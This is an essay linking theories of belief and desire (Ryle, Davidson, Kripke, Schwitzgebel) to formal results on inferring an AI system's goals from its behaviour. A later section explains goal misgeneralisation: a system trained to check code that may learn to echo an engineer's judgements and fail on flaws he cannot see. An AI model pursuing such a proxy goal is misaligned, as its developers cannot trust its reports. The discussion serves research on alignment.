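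Ryle did not think that inner causes should matter. He held that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". He thought that a blow causes a glass to break, and that the glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily. Similarly, a friend's mention of the time might cause a woman to look for her coat, but her belief is not a further inner cause.

Davidson objected in 1963 that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman leaves a party at a quarter to eleven. She wants to catch the last bus, which she believes leaves at eleven, and she wants to avoid her former husband, who she believes is about to arrive. Either reason would make sense of her leaving, but she may have left only because of the bus. Davidson argued that we need to say what makes this true, and that the best answer is that her belief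 and desire about the bus caused her to leave, and those about her former husband did not.

Someone who agrees with Ryle might use a counterfactual and say that she left because of the bus if she would have stayed had there been a later one. But perhaps she would then have remembered her former husband and left anyway, even though the bus was her actual reason for leaving. Other counterfactuals may help, such as whether she would have run if she had seen the bus pulling in early, but they seem to be evidence that the bus was her reason rather than what makes it her reason.

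Davidson later pointed out that a belief and desire can cause what someone does without being the reason he does it. A climber might want to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and believe he could do this by loosening his grip. If this thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip, his belief and desire have caused him to drop the man, but he hasn't done it for that reason. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases from a causal account of acting for a reason.

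### Whether dispositions are causes

Davidson's argument counts against Ryle, but it counts against dispositionalism in general only if dispositions cannot be causes. Other philosophers have disagreed with Ryle about this. *Finkish Dispositions* compares three of their positions, which appear here with Ryle's:

| View | What the fragility of a glass is | Does it help to cause the breaking? |
|---|---|---|
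| Ryle | the fact that the glass breaks easily | no |
| Armstrong | the structure that, with a blow, causes the glass to break | yes |
| Prior, Pargetter and Jackson | the property of having some such structure | no, only the structure does |
| Lewis | the property of having some such structure | yes |

Armstrong's view makes it easy to see how dispositions cause things. If the woman's belief about the bus is a state of her brain, it can cause her to look for her coat, just as other physical states have effects. The disadvantage, as with the cup and the ice, is that Rudolfo's belief about a bus would be a different property from hers.

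Prior and her colleagues avoid this disadvantage. But if a belief is the property of having some suitable state or other, and only the underlying state causes anything, then beliefs never cause actions such as looking for a coat. On Davidson's view that reasons explain actions by causing them, no one would then ever act because of a belief.

Lewis wanted to avoid saying either that fragility does nothing or that a glass breaks from two causes, its fragility and its structure, each of which would have been enough. He suggested that a single event joins with the blow to cause the breaking. This event is the glass's having a certain structure, and it is also, perhaps in a different sense, the glass's having *some* structure that makes it fragile. Lewis called this solution contentious, and he worded his analysis of dispositions so that he would not have to choose between Armstrong's view and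 Prior's.

If either Armstrong or Lewis is right, the candidate in Molière's play named a real cause. Opium contains something that causes sleep when swallowed, and "dormitive power" refers to it or is closely connected with it. The candidate's answer was unhelpful because he did not say what that something is. We would have to study opium to find out, and representationalists think we have already learned something similar about belief by studying the mind.

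### The psychological evidence

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum present dispositionalists with a dilemma. A disposition causes nothing until some event triggers it, so a dispositionalist may say that the disposition's causal basis is what causes the behaviour. If the basis of a belief is a brain state, they say, no one kind of brain state corresponds to a given belief, and it is hard to see how so many different states could reliably lead to behaviour. If the basis is psychological, the obvious candidates are mental representations, and then the theory hardly differs from representationalism.

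The first half of this dilemma is not very convincing. China cups and panes of ice both break reliably when hit, though different things make them fragile. Different brain states could likewise produce the same pattern of behaviour in different people. The second half depends on whether representations best explain what people do, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use experiments to argue that they do.

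In a 1956 study by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, some people had to sort playing cards into a pile of spades and clubs, and others into a pile of cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. With an ordinary pack, both instructions produce the same pile, but people who followed the second were slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the structure of what each group had in mind. A person with the second instruction recognises a spade as a spade and must then translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart".

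A dispositionalist can say that the two groups had different dispositions. If the pack had contained a joker, it would have belonged in the second group's pile but not the first's. Speed is also part of behaviour, and McDermott notes that Block's list would have to include pauses, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what causes the difference in speed, and calling it a disposition to be slow does not answer that question.

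Representationalists raise the same objection to dispositional accounts of people who have two names for one thing. A man may believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and deny that Samuel Clemens did. A representationalist can say that he has two representations of one author and has not connected them. A dispositionalist can describe how he would answer each question, but representationalists argue that this restates the difference we wanted to explain.

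Their main evidence about how beliefs change comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something conflicts with what they believe. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people the dull task of turning knobs full circle, 90 degrees at a time. The experimenters then paid each person either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the task had been fun. Afterwards, the people paid $1 said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. If rewards simply made people like things, the people paid $20 should have liked it more.

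Festinger's explanation, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum present it, is that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but $1 was not. The people paid $1 believed that they were good and that they had lied for almost nothing. They resolved this conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which meant that they had not lied.

Something similar happens when people choose between things they like about equally. Suppose someone ranks twelve record albums, then chooses either the sixth or the seventh to take home. When he ranks them all again later, the one he chose tends to rise and the other to fall. People with amnesia, who cannot form new conscious memories, show the effect too, which suggests that it does not depend on conscious reasoning. Psychologists have had trouble reproducing some dissonance effects, so the case for representationalism should not rest on any one of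 these studies.

Beliefs can also affect people in ways that everyday psychology would not lead us to expect. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in their encyclopedia entry *Belief*, describe an experiment in which some smokers had cigarettes with nicotine and others had cigarettes without it. The researchers told half of each group that their cigarettes contained nicotine and the other half that they did not. Believing they were getting nicotine reduced the smokers' cravings more than actually getting it.

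Two further findings concern the structure of thought. After reading "doctor", people recognise "nurse" as a word faster than they recognise "tree". This suggests that the mind stores concepts in a network and using one makes related ones easier to use, though it shows little about belief in particular. A study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues is more relevant. People read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and were then shown a 3 too briefly to notice it. They responded faster to an 8 afterwards, but an unnoticed 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3. If the sentence had merely linked the two numbers in their minds, we would expect the effect to work in both directions. It works only in the direction of a valid inference, as if the mind were applying a rule to the form of the sentence.

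Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that a belief is a relation to a structured representation, and that psychology can discover which relation by finding the laws that govern how people acquire, store and change beliefs. They therefore disagree with Schwitzgebel about conflicted people. One of his examples is a mother who insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but who grows suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes and is harsh about a friend whose child smokes it. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing and not believing that her son smokes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say she believes both that he does and that he doesn't, and stores the two beliefs separately. On their account, her friend's troubles bring both beliefs to mind at once, and she relieves the discomfort by condemning her friend.

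Their explanation goes further than Schwitzgebel's description, because it connects her harshness with the conflict. Their case that dispositions can't behave as beliefs do is weaker. For example, they cite evidence that a claim people reject because they distrust its source can become more convincing to them over time, and they find it unclear how a disposition could grow stronger without being exercised. But a rubber band left in a drawer becomes more disposed to snap without being stretched, because its material changes. A dispositionalist can likewise say that a change in the brain changes a person's dispositions.

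### Schwitzgebel's reply

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, accepts that a deeper explanation is better when we have one, but he denies that representationalism has justified its claim to provide one. He imagines someone who insists that every extravert has an inner switch set to "E", because otherwise we would have no causal explanation of why extraverts behave as they do. Something inside extraverts certainly explains their behaviour, but it need not be a switch, and we don't need to know what it is to say what extraversion is. He thinks the same is true of belief. Even if everyone who believes that *p* turns out to have a representation of *p*, a dispositionalist can accept this without making it part of the definition of belief.

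He also argues that representationalists have trouble saying which representations a person has. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he imagines that Cynthia knows there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She also seems to believe that there are fewer than five bottles there, fewer than six, and so on indefinitely. She believes that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, and about four bottles in the usual place. If such descriptions can vary in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. If she stored only one per cent of them, she would still have ten million representations about the beer.

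The usual solution is to say that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and can quickly work out the rest, which are tacit. Schwitzgebel objects that this attributes too many beliefs to people. Most people can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but they do not seem to believe it until they have done so. Dispositionalists face the same difficulty as representationalists in the case of the woman who had never considered whether 51 was prime.

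In Schwitzgebel's other objection, Cynthia either stores "there is Lucky Lager in the fridge" and works out "there is beer in the fridge", or does the reverse. There should be a real psychological difference between the two cases, but he doubts that we could ever detect it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had proposed a test. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but not the belief that there are fewer than 127, should agree to the first more quickly, because the second requires an inference. They admit that the test works only if other things are equal. Recalling an old password may take longer than judging that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush, which hardly anyone has considered before. Schwitzgebel thinks that differences in how long it takes to process the words would also affect the result.

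Representationalists face a related question, which Schwitzgebel calls the problem of causal specification. When Cynthia goes to the fridge, does she go because she represented that there was beer in the fridge, that there was Lucky Lager in the door, or something else? A strict representationalist has to say that some of these representations caused her to go and others did not. A dispositionalist can say that they are all fair descriptions of the same pattern, which is an advantage if there is no further fact about which one caused her to go. But Davidson's party guest shows that people sometimes act on one belief rather than another, so a dispositionalist still needs to explain why it makes sense to ask which belief someone acted on for the bus and the former husband but not for the beer and the Lucky Lager.

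### What the word "belief" is for

If psychologists find structured representations behind all human beliefs, we could treat "belief" the way many philosophers treat "water". People recognised water by its look and taste, but the word referred to a particular substance, so a different liquid that looked and tasted the same would not be water. Block uses this idea, which he takes from Putnam, to defend his verdict on the look-up machine. But "belief" may be more like "extravert", which applies to anyone who fits the pattern, whatever the inner cause.

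Schwitzgebel argues that two people can share a belief even if their inner workings differ, and he starts from why we want to know what people believe. You might want to know what your friend Trina thinks of plaid dungarees so that you can choose her a birthday present. You care about what she would do, say and feel, and about her inner workings only because they support these things. Now suppose that your friend Jordan reacts to dungarees exactly as Trina does but has very different inner workings. Even if we said that Trina "believes" they are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a word for what they have in common. We would use that word most of the time, especially about new acquaintances whose inner workings we had not examined, and Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that word.

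Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that a science should define its subject by whatever best explains it. They argue that if representations explain why beliefs lead to inferences and actions, then representations are part of what belief is. Schwitzgebel replies that this would give us a science of human, or perhaps mammalian, belief, and that we should not decide in advance that a creature with a different architecture has no beliefs.

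Schwitzgebel's argument about usefulness is strong for Trina and Jordan, because in the story they are guaranteed to react alike in every situation. In ordinary life we have no such guarantee. Someone who had watched Block's robot behave sensibly for a year might expect it to continue for another year, as a person would, but if its list covered only one year, it would stop doing so. Even people who agree with Schwitzgebel about what belief is therefore have a reason to care what is inside an agent, because they can use it to work out the agent's dispositions in situations where they haven't seen it act.

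## What observed behaviour implies about unseen conditions

Two people who watch Block's robot for a year could agree about everything it has done and disagree about what it will do next. Even if they somehow knew what the robot would do in every possible situation, they could still argue about what it was trying to achieve. It helps to keep two questions apart:

- Do all of an agent's dispositions together settle what its goal is?
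- Do the dispositions that an observer has seen at work settle the others?

A dispositionalist can hold that an agent's dispositions, taken together, determine its goal, but that the ones observed so far do not. Consider a dog that goes to the back door at six every evening, when its owner comes home that way. It may want to meet its owner, or it may want to get into the garden. If the owner came in at the front one evening, a dog that wanted to meet its owner would run to the front door, and a dog that wanted the garden would stay where it was. For a dispositionalist, the dog already has one of these goals because it is disposed to do one of these things, but someone who has watched it only on ordinary evenings can't tell which.

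Even a complete list of dispositions does not settle a goal by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* explains, an account of what gives a state its content needs both underlying facts and a principle that takes us from those facts to contents. Without the principle, we could match the facts with any contents we liked. Smith's and Stalnaker's definitions of desire are principles of this kind. Saul Kripke argued that no principle based on dispositions gives the right results.

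### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke's argument, which he published in 1982 and drew from Wittgenstein, is about meaning. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because until now she has used "plus" for a different operation, quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

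*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits both operations, so the sceptic asks what fact about her made it true that she meant addition. He is not asking how she can know what she meant, since he assumes that she remembers her whole past perfectly.

Her past answers can't be that fact. The obvious reply is that she was *disposed* to say 125 even before anyone asked. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, treats the point about past answers as a familiar lesson from Wittgenstein and considers Kripke's rejection of dispositions much more important and controversial.

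One of Kripke's objections is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give any answer about their sum. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic exploits this by redefining quaddition so that it agrees with addition for all the numbers she could handle and gives 5 for the rest. All her dispositions, as well as her past answers, then fit both operations.

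Kripke also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. If the woman tends to forget to carry a digit in long sums, she is disposed to give some wrong answers. If she meant whatever operation matched her answers, she would be performing an operation other than addition, and performing it perfectly. We would normally say that she means addition and sometimes gets it wrong. Kripke added that dispositions concern what she *would* say, whereas meaning concerns what she *ought* to say. Philosophers dispute whether meaning is normative in that way.

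The argument also applies to desires, because a desire divides situations into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Suppose a homing pigeon returns to its loft from anywhere within a thousand kilometres and would die of exhaustion if it started any further away. Its goal might be to reach the loft, or it might be to reach the loft if it starts within a thousand kilometres and otherwise to reach the sea. Everything the bird is disposed to do fits both descriptions. This seems less troubling than the case of addition, because we are sure that two enormous numbers have a sum and that it isn't 5, but few of us have firm views about what a pigeon wants when it is too far away to fly home.

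The objection from error is more serious for goals. Suppose a magnetic storm sends the pigeon to the wrong town. It may have been trying to get home and made a mistake, or it may always have been following a magnetic bearing that, until now, led to the loft. If its goal is whatever it is disposed to reach, it can never fail, and we would have to say it wanted to be in the wrong town. Smith's definition allows for failure through false beliefs, but we can only say which false belief the bird had if we already know where it was trying to go.

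### Ideal conditions

A natural reply is to define the goal by what the agent would do in ideal conditions. On this view, the woman would give the correct sum of any two numbers if she lived long enough, had a large enough memory and never lost concentration. Kripke answered that we have no idea what someone with such a brain would say, and that the change might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she would still intend to add, but that would assume she means addition, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

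The pigeon example is circular in the same way. Treating calm weather as ideal because a storm stops the bird from reaching its loft assumes that the loft is its goal. If the bird's goal is to fly along a magnetic bearing, the storm changes where the bearing leads but doesn't interfere with that goal. Scheffler's critics faced this difficulty when they tried to say what counts as an obstacle.

Defenders of dispositions reply that physicists idealise too, as when they describe how a body would move without friction, and nobody concludes that physics is empty. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* argues that following a rule consists in having a real disposition, which is responsible for a person's answers and so is distinct from them. On this view, the woman's slips could be cases where something masks the disposition. The difficulty is to identify the disposition without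 circularity, and the proposal is to form and test hypotheses, as scientists do.

If a homing pigeon circled over the wrong town and set off again, that would suggest it had made a mistake. If it settled down to roost, we might begin to think it had never been heading for the loft. Similarly, someone who forgets to carry a digit will usually withdraw her answer when a friend points out the error. But an agent may never correct some of its errors, so readiness to correct them can't be all that distinguishes a mistake from a different goal.

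### Two models that fit the same observations

Even if we know an agent's goal, we may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions, because that also depends on what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much observers who know an AI system's goal can infer about its behaviour in new conditions. They assume that the system, whatever its inner workings, behaves as if it had a model of the world and chose the action that is best on average according to that model. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its model is right about the effects of each of its possible actions in the conditions where people have observed the system.

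In their example, a system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not, and the system aims for the highest average outcome. Blood pressure is also recorded as 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which observers cannot tell apart directly:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
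|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 0 works for two of the five patient types and treatment 1 works for three, so the system prescribes treatment 1 when it has no other information about the patient.

Now suppose that the system has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was 1 already. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment at that blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that both reproduce the whole table above and disagree about these patients. With blood pressure fixed at 1, the models predict these outcomes:

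| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.2** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

Each average is the number of 1s in the column divided by five. A system with model A would prescribe treatment 1, and one with model B would prescribe treatment 0. Watching the system treat ordinary patients would not show which model it had, however many we observed.

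The observations do limit how strongly the system could prefer either treatment. We can measure this preference as the average outcome it expects from treatment 1 minus the average it expects from treatment 0. Treatment 1 is better for type 1, which is a fifth of the patients, and the treatments are equally good for type 4, so these two types contribute a fixed +0.2 to the difference. The other three types are 0.6 of the patients. In the worst case for treatment 1, all of them would do well with treatment 0 and badly with treatment 1, and the difference would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, as in model B.

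Treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 is −0.2 for types 1 and 4 and could be as low as −0.6 for the rest, so its worst case is −0.8. Model A gives only 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, because it predicts that type 2 would do badly with both treatments. A model on which treatment 1 also worked for type 2 would give −0.8 and still fit everything that observers had seen. Without any observations, the worst case for either treatment could have been −1. The observers have therefore learned something from the system's behaviour, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

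### What an observer can rule out

The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues covers any case in which someone fixes certain variables at known values. In such a case, observers can rule out an action if and only if some other action is certain to be better. To check this, they compare the other action's lowest possible average outcome with the doubtful action's highest, allowing for every model that fits the observations. In the example, treatment 1 could average between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither treatment is certain to be better, so observers can't rule out either.

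The "only if" part of the theorem means that when the comparison fails, there are two models that fit the observations but recommend different actions. A better analysis of the same data would not help choose between them.

Observers can infer more when the new condition was already common. Suppose that type 1 made up 60 per cent of patients, type 4 20 per cent, and the other three types together the remaining 20 per cent. Then, with blood pressure fixed at 1, treatment 1 would average at least 0.8 and treatment 0 at most 0.4. Observers could be sure that a grounded system would prescribe treatment 1, even though they had never seen it treat a patient on the second drug.

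Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing a system in several environments where it is grounded narrows the range of models further. But if the system learns only that something about its patients' blood pressure has changed, and not how, observers can't rule out anything from its past behaviour. Knowing how common each blood pressure is among the new patients can help. In one example, though, the system moves to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40 per cent. The lower limits for those patients are then −0.55 and −1, so observers still can't rule out either treatment.

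Some of a system's beliefs are harder to determine than what it will do. Under one definition, a decision is fair if a person would have had the same expected outcome had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that no behaviour could reveal whether a system regards its own decisions as fair in this sense. But we can use its behaviour to narrow down how much harm it expects a decision to do, compared with another it could have made.

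These results depend on the system's model being right about familiar conditions. If its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the limits in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The results depend even more on knowing what the system wants. Models A and B both belong to a system that wants its patients to do well, and they differ only about how to achieve this.

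The system may instead have its own idea of health, which doesn't necessarily match the outcome its developers measure. If a good measured outcome is at least 90 per cent likely to be good by the system's standard too, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, both limits fall to −1, and we can infer nothing from the system's behaviour with ordinary patients about what it will prescribe.

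### Different rewards, same choices

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. Researchers usually represent the agent's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent can take. The agent tries to maximise the total, counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. *Inverse* reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function from the agent's behaviour. It generally has no unique solution, because different reward functions can lead to the same choices.

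One way to change a reward function without changing the best choices is called potential shaping. We give every state a number, its potential Φ, and set the potential of any final state to 0. If γ is the discount that the agent applies to each later step, the new reward function is:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose a delivery robot can get from its depot to a customer through the park or the market, and γ is 0.5. We choose potentials of 4 for the depot, 6 for the park, and 0 each for the market and the customer.

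| Route | Old rewards | Old total | New rewards | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0, then 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −1, then 4 | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 |
| Market | 1, then 4 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | −3, then 4 | −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1 |

Both totals have fallen by 4, the potential of the depot, because the potentials of the places along the way cancel out. The robot will go through the park under either reward function, so its deliveries can't show which one it has.

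A dispositionalist need not worry about this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that potential shaping preserves the best choices in every environment. If two reward functions would never lead to different choices, it seems reasonable to say that they describe the same goal.

Other differences between reward functions are hidden only while the world works as it does now. Imagine an agent that can press a button to get a red ball or a blue ball with equal probability, or not press and get a reward of 4. One agent values a red ball at 10 and a blue ball at 0, and another has the opposite values. Both expect 5 from pressing the button, so both press it. Then someone adjusts the machine to give out red balls nine times in ten. The agent that likes red now expects 9 and keeps pressing,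 but the agent that likes blue expects 1 and stops. A dispositionalist can say that they had different goals all along, because they were always disposed to respond differently to the adjustment.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for many sources of data about an agent, including its choices, a reward function can fit all the data and still assign any average reward to actions whose effects have since changed. The proof requires rewards to depend on the state an action leads to, as they do with the red and blue balls.

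Agents that choose imperfectly can reveal more about their goals than perfect ones. If an agent takes better options more often but sometimes takes worse ones, the frequencies show how much better it rates one option than another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that in a standard model of such agents, behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping. Knowing the reward for one action in every state is enough to remove the remaining ambiguity. For example, in a well-known economic model of when to replace bus engines, the researcher takes the cost of a new engine as given and uses it to infer the other rewards.

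### Goals and mistakes

These methods assume that we know how competently the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. They therefore ask whether all of an agent's behavioural dispositions together determine its goal, rather than whether the observed dispositions determine the unobserved ones.

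Suppose Nora makes tea every afternoon, but about once a week she forgets it and it goes cold. Here are four ways to divide her into a goal and a planner:

| What Nora wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| to drink hot tea | sensibly, but she is forgetful |
| to avoid drinking hot tea | she always does what a forgetful person with the opposite desire would do |
| nothing | she would behave in the same way whatever she wanted |
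| to do exactly what she does at each moment | perfectly |

All four fit everything Nora would ever do. Any goal fits if we choose the right planner. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory in such cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

By this measure, the sensible interpretation is not the simplest. Any interpretation that fits Nora lets us work out her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The interpretations on which she wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what she does, add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the simplest that fit. The interpretation that reverses her desire is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

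These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could rig a language to favour a particular answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible interpretation is more complicated than the strange ones because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to the bias.

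People judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone.

A dispositionalist can accept this and still say that Nora's dispositions determine her goal, because the dispositionalist's definition of a goal already contains such assumptions. On Stalnaker's definition of desire, the reversed interpretation is false because Nora knows how to avoid hot tea but is not disposed to do so. The interpretation that she wants nothing is also false, because she is disposed to get tea by whatever means she thinks will work.

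The interpretation that Nora wants to do exactly what she does is harder to rule out, because it implies that she always succeeds. We could require a goal to be an outcome that the agent can reach by several routes, as theories of goal-directed systems do. Nora can boil water in a kettle or a pan, but there is only one way to do exactly what she does. These principles are part of an account of what having a goal is and did not come from watching Nora, so someone who rejects the account has no reason to accept what it implies about her.

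### Training that fits more than one goal

Even with the right account of goals, an AI system's developers may not know which goal they have given it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviours are best for both in all the training conditions. Suppose developers want a system to say whether computer code is correct, and they reward it for matching the answers of an engineer who makes no mistakes during training. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then require the same answers during training, but opposite answers if the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

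Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about such cases. If a training method might produce any system that performs as well as possible in training, and the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that would lead to very bad results elsewhere by the intended standard, the method may produce a system that pursues the other goal in new conditions. This is goal misgeneralisation, which experimenters have also produced in practice. With the models of blood pressure, one goal could lead to different behaviour because of different beliefs. Here, even if the system knew everything about the code and the engineer, its developers still couldn't predict its answers.

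The lemma shows what may happen but doesn't establish how likely it is. Real training methods probably favour some systems over others that perform equally well, and they might favour the intended goal. But developers would need a reason to think so other than the system's performance in training, which would be the same for both goals.

Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation to exclude mere incompetence by requiring that the system be good at pursuing some other goal in the new conditions. As Nora's case shows, this requirement is weak unless we limit what can count as a goal, since we could describe many incompetent systems as perfectly pursuing the goal of doing what they do. A system that gives the engineer's answer about every kind of code is more plausibly pursuing another goal than one that answers at random.

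### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Observers can infer more about an agent's goals if they make assumptions about its errors. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that errors are random and that an agent chooses worse options less often. These methods work badly when people repeatedly make the same mistake. An observer using one would conclude that a man who tries to give up smoking and fails every evening wants to smoke every evening. Researchers have had some success in allowing for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, but they have to decide in advance which biases to look for.

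Assumptions about how the world works can also tighten the limits. Bellot and colleagues show that this happens if observers know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the patient's outcome once they account for a third, measured factor. In the original example, the patient's type was such a hidden factor.

Observing the agent in more environments helps if the remaining candidate explanations predict different behaviour there. An evening when the owner used the front door might show whether the dog wants its owner or the garden, which a hundred more ordinary evenings would not. Skalse and colleagues expect data from several environments to make reward functions less ambiguous. But such data can't by themselves separate goals from errors, because Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

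One proposal is to look inside the agent as well as at its behaviour. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold and let Bob have it. She calls. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and believe from his manner that he does have them. The two goals are opposites, but each explains the call when combined with a different belief about Bob's hand.

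If Alice were a computer program, we could tell the two versions of her apart by reading the code. One would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *below* a half. But we would have to be right about what the quantities in the program stood for. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that working this out is difficult, especially when the program is a human brain.

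If we can't read Alice's thoughts, we could test what she wants by showing her Bob's cards before she decides. With the better hand, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted Bob to have it. Her choice would no longer depend on a guess about Bob's hand, but the test still assumes that she knows the rules of poker and is trying to get what she wants.

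## Testing AI systems for beliefs and goals by changing their situation

Showing Alice the cards would test what she wants by changing what she knows. AI researchers have written formal definitions of agency and belief that rely on such changes, including two from 2022 and 2023 that later work has taken up. More recently, researchers have run such tests on large AI systems. Unlike anyone studying Alice, they can copy a system and put each copy in a different situation. One copy's behavior then shows what the other would have done in the same situation.

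### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

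Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

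An experimenter can change how often the cheese is on the right or how often the mouse slips, then give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. A mouse that just likes turning right will keep turning right in both cases. Without those trials, the experiment shows only how the mouse's old habits turn out in new surroundings.

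A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, although it passes the tests of plasticity and persistence. Those tests disturb the room, whereas Kenton and colleagues change what the thermostat's signals do. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) describes a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that when the room gets cold, the thermostat makes it colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the finished system usually won't adapt, but retraining would produce one that did. This makes agency depend partly on history, as desire does for Millikan and Papineau, and lets the observer decide how much of that history to include.

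In later work, Friedl and colleagues build on the definition by representing an agent as a function from changes in its environment to ways of acting. In one of their examples, a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the system is good at its job, it stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

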